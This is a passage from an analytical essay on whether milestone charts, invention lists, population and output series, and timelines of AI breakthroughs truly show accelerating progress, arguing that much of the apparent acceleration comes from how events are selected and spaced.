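Kelly was right about the milestone chart, but he gave the wrong reason. He wrote that any function on a double-logarithmic graph will show a singularity at time zero, which isn't true of exponential growth. If the rate of invention had grown exponentially, Franklin's points would have levelled off. His chart would have pointed to a singularity in 1800 only if he had chosen events as modern list makers seem to, with gaps proportional to their distance from his own time. Kelly's claim therefore depends on how the events are chosen, which he didn't discuss.

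Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the charts showed only past acceleration. He said he used "singularity" to refer to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinite growth. He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences change as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the network's doubling from 10 million to 20 million nodes helped transform the world.

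Kurzweil makes a good point about consequences, and he is right that the line can't be extended into the future, because a logarithmic axis that counts years before the present never reaches the present. But Drum extended the line only through the 30 years before he wrote, which the axis does cover. If the line describes how fast milestones arrived, it should hold for those years too. To defend the chart as evidence of past acceleration, Kurzweil also gives up its value as a forecast. But a list maker following the halving rule would have drawn the same line even if nothing had accelerated.

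### How much does a near-perfect fit prove?

Korotayev's hyperbola fits both Modis's list and Panov's with an R² of 0.999, which is the strongest evidence that the milestone curve reflects more than how people choose milestones. The exponent impressed Korotayev most. He had allowed the rate to vary with any power of the time remaining, and the best-fitting powers were 1.003 and 1.01, very close to 1, the power for a simple hyperbola. He took this as a sign of a law that has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

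A list of events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale gives an exponent of exactly 1, whatever the events are. This spacing also explains the other constant, which was close to 2 for both lists. In the formula derived above, this constant is 1 divided by *s*, so a value near 2 means that each gap is about half of the time remaining. The constant therefore measures how finely the author divided history. If another author covered the same period with twice as many events, still evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, the constant would rise from 2 to about 3.4.

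The constant also depends on which event the rate is assigned to. Korotayev divides 1 by the gap between two events and assigns the result to the earlier one. Panov's last event, in 1991, is therefore not a point on the chart and is used only to give the 1950 event a rate of one per 41 years. If Korotayev had assigned each rate to the later event, a list with halving gaps would have a constant of 1 instead of 2. He mentions in a footnote that a slightly different calculation would give a number close to 1. So these values are not constants of nature, though they do show that Modis and Panov divided history about equally finely.

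The high R² has a similar explanation. Korotayev calculates the rate from the dates of two neighbouring events and plots it against the time remaining, which he calculates from one of the same dates. The next event on a list always falls between the current one and the present, so the gap between the two events can never be longer than the current event's age, and on a logarithmic list it is rarely much shorter. Over such a wide range of ages, this is enough to keep the points close to a line. Even events scattered at random over a logarithmic timeline would typically give an R² of about 0.97. The increase from 0.97 to 0.999 reflects how regular the spacing is, and the buckets can explain that regularity in Modis's list.

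Korotayev also let the fitting procedure choose the end date, which can only improve the fit. Moving the end date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time between the invention of agriculture and the end date by less than 0.3%, but the time between the transistor and the end date by 58%. The 2029 date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. The last usable point in both lists is 1950, so neither has data from the 75 years before its supposed singularity.

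Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem. They calculate a rate of evolution by dividing how much a species changed by how long the change took, and for decades they have found higher rates over shorter intervals. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported this pattern in fossils in 1983. If the pattern were real, it might mean that life evolves faster today than it used to, or that short periods need a different theory of evolution from long ones.

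O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that measurement error explains nearly all of it. The measured rate is

(true change + error) / time = true rate + error / time

The measurement error doesn't depend on how far apart the samples are. If a species hasn't changed, error might still make two measurements of its length differ by a millimetre. With samples 10 years apart, the species would seem to have changed by 0.1 millimetres a year, a thousand times faster than with samples 10,000 years apart. The error's contribution to the calculated rate, plotted against the time between samples, is a hyperbola, and over short intervals it is much larger than the true rate.

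O'Meara and Beaulieu examined five datasets, covering DNA changes, body size, the formation of new species and extinctions, and found a hyperbolic component in all of them. They then randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals and recalculated the rates. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model explained 86.9% of the variation in rates when fitted to the real data and an average of 85.6% when fitted to shuffled data. As a control, they simulated species forming at a constant rate, without measurement error, and the estimated rates were flat. In very noisy simulations, their method sometimes found a trend where the true rate was constant. But the shuffling test doesn't depend on getting the trend right, and it shows that little of the pattern comes from any real link between change and time.

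The statistician Karl Pearson warned about this kind of error more than a century ago. In O'Meara and Beaulieu's retelling, an imp shuffles the bones of a set of skeletons. A biologist then divides the lengths of the thigh and shin bones by the length of the upper arm bone, finds that the two ratios are strongly correlated, and takes this as proof that the bones are grouped into the right skeletons. The ratios are correlated because they have the same denominator.

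Milestone charts are an extreme case because Modis gives every milestone the same importance, whereas biologists at least measure how much a species has changed. Swapping the steam engine with the first burials, or even shuffling all the names among the dates, would not move any point on the chart.

Rates of change can also be higher over short intervals for a real reason. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), which compared 573 rates of cultural change with 503 rates of biological evolution, explains that many changes cancel out over long periods, which lowers the net rate. Milestone lists may show the same pattern, because they include some breakthroughs from the last decade whose effects won't last but leave out similar ones from earlier centuries whose effects have already faded.

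So the straight line on Kurzweil's chart would appear if history had accelerated towards a singularity in our time, but also if authors in our time spaced their events logarithmically. The line gives little reason to prefer either explanation, and both could be partly right. Nor does it show that the pace of history was constant. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* refers to its author's earlier argument that world population growth could account for the acceleration of the past two thousand years. It still suspects that population growth was the main cause over that period, with selection adding to the effect. It doesn't measure how much each contributed, because the milestone lists are so sparse and arbitrary that the attempt might not be worth the trouble.

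## What biases have been found in lists of inventions and discoveries?

Researchers have found that a list of inventions depends on when its author was writing, how finely they divided events, which theory they had in mind and how far back the records go. These biases can make progress seem to speed up or slow down, whereas logarithmic spacing, as in the milestone charts, always makes it seem to speed up. A physicist concluded from one of the longest lists that innovation had peaked in 1873.

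### Recency and hindsight

In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), the political scientist Charles Murray tried to list the great achievements in science and the arts without relying on one person's taste, by comparing histories and reference works in each field. A person counts as significant if at least half of the qualified sources for a field mention them, as the blogger nomagicpill explains in *Analysis and review of Murray's Human Accomplishment*. The inventory covers 800 BCE to 1950 and contains 4,002 significant people and 1,560 significant events.

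Murray ended his inventory at 1950 because of what the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calls epochcentric bias, the tendency to give more recognition to more recent work. Murray wrote that the cutoff "avoids the worst" of this bias, and that the bias would be a problem only if recent achievements made up a large part of the inventory, which they don't. The second argument is weak because recent achievements could be a small part of the inventory and still be overrepresented.

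The cutoff allows at least half a century for judging each event's importance, but it doesn't make earlier periods comparable with one another. When Murray published the book, 1900 was one century in the past and 1500 was five. If recognition fades gradually, the inventory will still favour the nineteenth century over the sixteenth. The inventory also omits the decades since 1950, which matter most to anyone who thinks progress is speeding up now.

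nomagicpill considers using sources from different periods, so that their biases offset one another, but a book from 1930 can't mention anything from the following twenty years. Such a book would still be useful for the years before 1930. If it gave the 1920s far more space than a modern book does, the difference would be a rough measure of how much authors exaggerate their own recent past.

Uneven coverage of different periods can distort conclusions about other subjects. In the 1920s, Catharine Cox found that among famous historical figures, the more eminent had been more intelligent. A 1976 analysis that Simonton summarises in *Select Publication Abstracts* attributed this correlation to unreliable data and, above all, to a bias in how the sample was spread over time.

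Patent citations give a rough idea of how attention to older inventions fades. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, counted 42.6 million citations in US patents granted between 1980 and 2010. Only about 17% were to patents from before 1976, partly because there were so many newer patents to cite. But the average age of the cited patents hardly changed over the decades. If historians used citations to identify important inventions, each generation of historians would find most of these inventions in its own recent past.

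### How finely a list divides events

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) used a much longer list than the milestone charts do. The list, from *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, has 8,583 entries, 7,198 of them from after the Dark Ages. Huebner divided the number of events per year by world population. He fitted a modified bell curve to the result, and the curve peaked in 1873.

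The peak depends on dividing by population. Huebner told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that the current rate was seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. The table multiplies such rates by world population to get the yearly totals. The rates for 1873 and 2024 come from Huebner's fitted curve.

| Year | Events per year per billion people | World population (billions) | Events per year |
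|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 7 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Early 2000s | 7 | 6.4 | 45 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 3 | 8.1 | 24 |

The total number of events per year rose about elevenfold between 1600 and the early 2000s, and it more than doubled after the supposed peak in 1873. Huebner said innovation per head would fall back to its Dark Ages rate in 2024, but even that rate would mean slightly more events than in 1873. The rate per head measures the average person's productivity, while the total is closer to what people usually mean by the pace of progress. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth.

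He also estimated that by 2004 humanity had reached 85% of the technology that will ever be economically feasible. This figure follows largely from his choice to fit a bell curve. A bell curve always falls back towards zero, so any such fit implies a finite total number of events.

The list also divides events more finely in some periods than in others. Between 1981 and 2003, it has 37 entries for individual space shuttle missions, or roughly one in every 25 entries for those years. Bunch and Hellemans did not treat sailing voyages this way. Huebner argued that the shuttle entries make his conclusion safer, because removing minor improvements from the recent part of the list would make the decline steeper.

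That holds only if the authors recorded too many recent events, but they may also have missed some. John Smart, who studied technological acceleration at a small think tank, told Adler that progress increasingly takes place "under the hood". A modern car depends on an enormous amount of computation in its design and supply chain, but nobody lists each step as an invention. Huebner replied that anything the chroniclers of technology don't notice is probably minor. But the dispute is about whether chroniclers notice the right things, and 37 shuttle entries suggest that they notice spectacular events more readily than important ones. The book also came out in 2004, which left little time to judge the latest entries.

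Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to lists that show acceleration, including the one Kurzweil drew up for his own countdown chart. Huebner at least took his events from two authors who had compiled them for another purpose, so he couldn't pick the ones that suited him. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that researchers instead track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He added that only some of these had grown exponentially.

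### Lists compiled to test a theory

Economists have argued for decades about whether major innovations come in clusters. The debate grew out of the theory of long waves, which holds that the economy speeds up and slows down in cycles of roughly fifty years. In 1939, Joseph Schumpeter linked each upswing to radical innovations, but according to *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), he never claimed that unrelated radical innovations cluster in time. In 1975, Gerhard Mensch went further and argued that "basic innovations", those that create new industries, cluster during depressions. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) explains that Mensch thought companies risk adopting radically new technology only when the old kind has stopped being profitable.

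To test the idea, Mensch had to decide which innovations were basic and when each one happened. Neither is straightforward. The steamship, for example, could date from the first commercially successful ship or from the first Atlantic crossing. In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's source as unrepresentative and questioned both his selection of innovations and his dates. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, agreed that Mensch's list had too few innovations from the early years of economic upswings. This omission made innovations seem to cluster more tightly in depressions than they did.

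Kleinknecht tried to reduce the influence of any one compiler by pooling three lists: Mensch's 133 innovations, Jacob van Duijn's 158, and Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth's 170. An innovation on all three lists counted three times, since the compilers agreed that it was basic. Kleinknecht found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century but two clear waves after it, each starting about 10 to 15 years before an economic wave.

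Kleinknecht's result depended on where he drew the boundaries between periods. He took his periods from the economic waves, moved them 12 years earlier, and compared the average number of innovations in the supposedly strong and weak periods. Solomos Solomou had applied Mensch's narrower periods to van Duijn's list and found a pattern that looked almost random. Kleinknecht got similar results with shifts of 10 and 15 years, but that didn't test whether other ways of dividing the two centuries would have worked as well.

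In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) instead combined van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date when the two disagreed. They then analysed the counts with Poisson regression. If events arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Triple counting would have broken this equality. With an average of one innovation a year, the mean and variance are both 1. If each innovation is counted three times, the mean becomes 3 and the variance 9, so purely random events look clustered.

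Silverberg and Verspagen tested several precise definitions of clustering, and only the weakest held up. The data were overdispersed, meaning that the number of innovations varied more from year to year than a Poisson distribution would predict. Some periods were unusually busy, but not necessarily at regular intervals or during depressions. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that those who claimed clusters of innovations drove long waves had gone further than the evidence supported.

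De Groot and Franses nevertheless found five cycles in the same pooled data, which cover 1764 to 1976 and never have more than eight innovations in a year. They tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. When they put all five into one model, two were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With so many candidates, some would probably have fitted fairly well by chance. They noticed that the lengths were close to numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and said they would need more evidence to explain this.

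Their model also has an upward trend, with the number of basic innovations per year growing by about 1% annually, or ninefold over the whole period. This acceleration could be real, but recency bias would produce the same trend. De Groot and Franses warn that such lists reflect the personal biases of their compilers and are unreliable near their end dates. The trend also differs from Huebner's. From 1873 to 1976 it rises about as fast as world population, so the rate per person stays roughly level, while Huebner's curve falls by more than a third.

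### Records that start too late

Even a complete official record can mislead if it starts too late. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that both scientific papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They used the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that consolidates existing knowledge to 1 for work that makes it obsolete. The index assumes that after a disruptive invention, people cite the invention itself and stop citing what came before it. A simplified version of the formula is

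CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later patents that cite only the invention, *B* the number that cite both the invention and its predecessors, and *R* the number that cite only the predecessors.

The patent data left out citations to anything published before 1976. Suppose four later patents cite an invention from 1980, and three of them also cite its predecessors from the 1960s. The correct score is (1 − 3) / 4, or −0.5. With the predecessors missing, all four patents seem to cite only the invention, and the score is 4 / 4, or 1. In a real example from Macher and colleagues, a patent from 1980 cited 13 earlier ones, all published between 1958 and 1974, so the data showed it with no predecessors.

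When Macher and colleagues restored the missing citations, the average score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09. The score for 2010 was 0.05 either way, because by then few patents cited anything from before 1976. The missing citations therefore accounted for 88% of the reported decline. When Macher and colleagues left out citations to patents from before 1986 and before 1996, in separate tests, a similar false decline appeared just after each cutoff.

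The score still falls from 0.09 to 0.05. Macher and colleagues call this decline marginal because it covers only 2% of the index's full range, but the score also lost nearly half of its starting value.

The original analysis also ignored citations to published patent applications, which US patents have been able to include since late 2000. This omission makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. After both corrections, the number of patents in the most disruptive group more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. But the total number of patents also grew quickly, from an average of about 118,000 a year in 1980–2010 to 277,000 in 2011–2016, so the share of highly disruptive patents may not have risen.

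Here, the missing data made innovation seem to slow down. Leaving out recent cases that are still unfinished can instead make progress seem to speed up, as it does with AI benchmarks.

### Why agreement between lists is not enough

The best evidence for Huebner's curve is that other people's lists produce similar curves. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports comparisons by Michael Woodley, who found that Huebner's index had a correlation of 0.865 with Murray's data and 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. This partly answers Kurzweil, because it makes it unlikely that the curve comes from a peculiarity of Bunch and Hellemans. A third index also correlated well with Huebner's, but it tests only the choice of population, because it used the same events from Bunch and Hellemans and divided them by the population of developed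 countries instead.

A high correlation shows that two lists have something in common, which could be the history they describe or a bias of their authors. The count for any period on one list can be written as

count = true rate + shared bias + the list's own error

Suppose that the true rate of innovation never changed, and that a shared bias causes 85% of the variation in each of two lists while independent errors cause the other 15%. The lists would have a correlation of 0.85, even though neither contains any information about changes in that rate. Averaging 13 such lists, the number that Modis collected, would shrink the independent errors from 15% of the original variation to about 1%. The average would be smoother and look more convincing, but the shared bias would remain just as large.

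Kleinknecht recognised this problem when he pooled the three lists of innovations, but he thought pooling would fail to help only if all three had exactly the same bias. Pooling does reduce the errors that the lists don't share, but it leaves any shared part of their biases intact, even if the biases aren't identical. The lists also weren't fully independent. Van Duijn knew Mensch's list, as did Haustein and Neuwirth, and both of their lists overlapped strongly with it. Those two lists were compiled independently of each other and overlapped only modestly.

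Murray's rule that half the sources must mention a person has the same limitation. It excludes people whom only one author favors, but if most authors overrate the same period, people from that period will still be included. Using sources from several countries can help correct for national pride. Recency is harder to correct for, because all modern sources were written at about the same time.

Long, smooth series also correlate easily. Woodley (2012), in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, analysed 51 decades of data for a theory that links innovation rates to inherited intelligence. Neighbouring decades resemble each other, so the data provide much less evidence than 51 independent observations would. Two curves that each rise for centuries and then fall can be highly correlated even if they peak decades apart.

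Agreement between studies is also limited as evidence. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, so they are partly assessing their own finding. Twenty of the studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and many use the CD index or a closely related measure. Repeating an analysis with the same data and measure won't reveal a fault in either.

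Wu and colleagues argue that a measurement error wouldn't produce exceptions such as fetal surgery, where disruptiveness has risen. But Macher and colleagues found that the error from missing citations varied widely between fields. It was largest for mechanical patents, which tend to cite older work, and smallest for information technology. An error can therefore produce a decline in one field and not in another.

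The studies that don't use citations are better evidence because missing citations can't bias them, though they have other faults. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that leading companies were losing their positions to rivals less often. Some of the alternatives are weaker evidence. A study of car models from 2014 to 2023 found that the earlier ones were more disruptive, which may be partly because their predecessors weren't in the data.

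Huebner also checked his result against US patents. The Patent Office counts patents when it grants them, so historians' later judgments of importance can't change the numbers. Patents per head of the US population peaked in 1916, more than forty years after the peak in his list of events, and rose again in the 1990s. The patent record supports a long decline per head, but patent law changed a great deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute points out, so a patent from 1990 doesn't represent the same amount of invention as one from 1916.

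## Did history accelerate by measures that need no list?

Some long-run measures, such as world population and total economic output, don't depend on anyone's choice of events. A historian can leave a thirteenth-century invention off a list as unimportant, but everyone alive then counts towards world population. Growth in both measures sped up, most clearly between about 1500 and the 1960s. The figures for earlier periods are too rough to show whether the acceleration began thousands of years ago.

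### World population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that they suspected of merely repeating another. Their best fit was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. This is almost a simple hyperbola, and the estimates typically deviate from it by about 7%. The exact day on which it reaches infinity, 13 November 2026, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper itself gave a margin of 5.5 years either way.

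The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) extends the series back a million years and formally models the feedback between people and inventions that Korotayev describes. Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. If technology also determines how many people the land can feed, the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, and the population follows a hyperbola. In Kremer's data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

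Random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide this pattern. If an estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what Kremer found. The pattern also appears when the periods are all about 200 years long, so it doesn't come from comparing long intervals with short ones, which distorts measured rates of evolution. From 400 to 1800, yearly growth in successive periods was 0.03%, 0.05%, 0.09%, 0.15%, −0.01%, 0.22% and 0.25%, and from 1800 to 1990 it was 0.94%. The period of negative growth included the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

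The population curve also doesn't end close to the time when someone draws it, whereas milestone curves tend to. A simple hyperbola drawn in 1700 through Kremer's figures for the years 1 and 1700 would have reached infinity in about 2350.

Population has since diverged from the hyperbola, but sources disagree about when. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident in the late 1970s. Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) says the formula worked until the 1990s. The table compares the formula with Kremer's figures.

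| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Population at end of decade, formula (billions) | Population at end of decade, actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but population had been growing faster than the formula predicted, so it was still above the predicted level in 1990. A chart of population levels therefore did not show the change for more than twenty years. For 2024, the formula gives 63 billion people, nearly eight times the actual population.

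This bend doesn't show that technology slowed down. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, people eventually have fewer children as they grow richer, so population stops keeping pace with technology. Output is a more useful measure for recent centuries.

### World output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Each figure in the series is population multiplied by estimated output per person. The series starts in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people produced $400 each, roughly enough to subsist on. That made gross world product $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, after adjusting for inflation.

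Roodman had estimates of output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and more frequent ones after that. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that output per person rose along with population. The early part of the series therefore mostly repeats the population series and can't independently confirm Kremer's result.

Roodman's model can be written informally as

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B* + constant + random shocks

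If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

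The real economy has at times grown faster than this curve and at times slower. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, predicted output at various dates using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicted. The median end date also moved back 16 years, from 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019.

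Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says that growth in output per person has been constant for 150 years in the richest countries. In the United States, it has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. Yet on Modis's 2002 list, the next milestone comes 125 years after the steam engine but only 50 years after modern physics.

Economic statistics miss many gains in the quality and variety of goods. To correct for this, the economist Brad De Long added a factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000. Roodman left this correction out because quality and variety had also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. Applying it only to the recent period would by itself create some acceleration.

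### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data can't support the claim that growth has been hyperbolic since agriculture began. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump explains this at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

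Whether population growth appears to accelerate can depend on a single uncertain number. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, those rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, which is a slowdown. The higher figure is 50% above Kremer's, and the database that Roodman used to judge uncertainty allows an error of 75% for that date.

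Published estimates of early population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence because, as Roodman explains, researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports, for example, that Angus Maddison, whose output estimates Roodman used, relied heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer for the period before 1500.

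The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the weak data removes only one argument for a smooth curve. He said the better data since 1500 show continued acceleration, which a few separate exponentials fit badly. Roodman objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth is proportional to size (*B* = 1), although any *B* above zero can lead to infinity. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which may all be in the past.

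A third option, between these two, is to split the record into three hyperbolas, as Nielsen (2015) does in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*. They end in 500 BCE, 1200 and 1950, with transitions in between. Such different curves can describe the same history, which supports Garfinkel's view that the early data can't show which is right. The acceleration since 1500 is much better established, but it covers only a small part of the period on Kurzweil's charts.

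### The price of computation

Computing has a more direct measure, calculations per second per dollar. This has risen so much since about 1900 that the choice of machines does not matter. Kurzweil traces its growth through five technologies, most recently the integrated circuits of Moore's law.

Steady exponential growth in this measure wouldn't count as acceleration in the stricter sense, but Kurzweil says that the doubling time has also shortened. For the number of transistors on a chip, the doubling time at first lengthened. Modis points out that Moore's law originally had the number doubling every year, but that Gordon Moore changed this to every two years in 1975. Growing investment may also explain part of the trend, in which case cheaper computing doesn't show that each engineer was making faster progress.

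### Breakthroughs per person

If population growth sped up, milestones could also have come faster without anyone becoming more inventive. The blog post *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) proposed this as a simpler explanation of Kurzweil's chart. It compared Modis's milestones with world population and found a roughly constant ratio over the past two thousand years.

The table repeats the comparison using the dates Modis published in 2002 and Kremer's population figures, interpolated where necessary. The number of milestones per century is 100 divided by the gap in years to the next milestone.

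| Milestone | Milestones per century | World population (billions) | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.016 | 0.004 | 3.9 |
| Wheel, writing | 0.040 | 0.015 | 2.7 |
| Democracy, city-states | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Zero and decimals | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Printing, scientific method | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
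| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The ratio is closer to one than to two, but it has indeed stayed fairly level since the time of Greek democracy, while the number of milestones per century rose more than twentyfold. Before that, the ratio was several times higher.

Logarithmic spacing would give the same result. If each gap on a list made in about 2000 is about half the time remaining, milestones arrive at a rate of about 2 / (2000 − *t*) per year, where *t* is the year. Population followed roughly 179 billion / (2027 − *t*). Dividing the first by the second gives a little over one milestone per century per billion people, except in the last few decades, because the time terms nearly cancel. A list maker using the halving rule would therefore have found a nearly constant ratio even if breakthroughs had arrived at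 a steady pace. The terms nearly cancel because the population formula happens to go to infinity in 2027, close to when Modis and Kurzweil were writing.

Kremer has better evidence that population matters, and it doesn't depend on a list of milestones. Among regions that had no technological contact with one another before 1500, those that started with more people had faster technological change. This supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but it doesn't support any particular number of breakthroughs per person.

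### Modis's forecasts

Forecasts offer another test, because a list maker can't choose events that haven't happened yet. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In his 2020 update, Modis took their absence as support for his S-curve, which put the next milestone around 2033. He thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

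But someone still has to decide whether a milestone has occurred. A supporter of the exponential could nominate the smartphone for 2008, gene editing with CRISPR for 2015, and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) for 2018. Modis would probably reply that these aren't as important as agriculture or the steam engine. He may be right, but he was judging them only a few years later, and the success of his own forecast depended on his verdict.

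His later lists show how much depends on this judgment. Modis now includes a milestone dated 2023, which combines AI, big data and social media. That is 15 years after the first date predicted by the exponential and ten years before the first predicted by the S-curve, so it fits the S-curve somewhat better. But social media was already popular by 2008. If Modis had given it a separate entry for that year, the entry would have matched the exponential's first predicted date.

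Modis has also split up the 2033 cluster. AI now has its own milestone, while nanotechnology and bioengineering have moved to the next one, which Modis expects in 2050–2052. That forecast comes from a new curve fitted to a revised list, so it can't count as a success for the old curve.

Modis also links milestones to population, but he compares them with the number of people added each year, while the blog post's rule uses the total population. On his fitted curve, the number added peaked in 1997, and he suggests that complexity follows about 25 years later, when those children have grown up. While population is still rising but more slowly, Modis's version implies fewer milestones per century and the blog post's implies more. At the blog post's rate of one milestone per century per billion people, about two should have arrived between 1995 and 2026. Modis counts one after the internet, but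 adding a single event to his list would remove the difference.

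## Do lists of AI breakthroughs show acceleration?

Lists of AI breakthroughs compiled afterwards can't show acceleration, because they have the same problem as charts of historical milestones. Lists of tasks and open problems drawn up in advance are better evidence. They show that AI reached some goals, above all in mathematics, decades earlier than experts expected. But progress can be faster than expected without accelerating, and these lists have too few comparable items to show how the pace has changed.

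### Timelines written afterwards

Short histories of AI usually run from chess and Go to language models and mathematics. Here is a typical one, with each milestone's age as of December 2026.

| Event | Date | Age (years) | Years to next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion | May 1997 | 29.6 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
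| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| A mathematician and an AI prove the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | – | – | – |

The gaps shrink from nearly 19 years to ten weeks. But each gap is roughly 60 to 80% of the earlier event's age, as we would expect if the author spaced events logarithmically. Another author could choose equally real events and find no trend. For example, programs also beat the world backgammon champion in 1979, took the world checkers title in 1994 and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adding these to the chess and Go victories gives gaps of 15, 3, 14 and 5 years.

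Like Modis's list, this one divides recent events more finely than earlier ones. A single chess match represents decades of research, while two mathematical results from the same autumn have separate entries. A historian in 2050 might merge the last three rows into "AI masters mathematics", which would remove the two shortest gaps.

Breakthrough lists also leave out failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a project that counted them. A team tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. If the team had tried 670 similar problems with the same success rate, it would have had 230 improvements to announce instead of 23, although the system would have been no better. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*,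 an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. We can't calculate a success rate from that number without knowing how many problems the company tried.

### Tasks that stop counting as intelligence

People also tend to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Computer scientists call this the AI effect. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess once seemed to require deep thought, but after Deep Blue won, many people attributed its victory to fast calculation.

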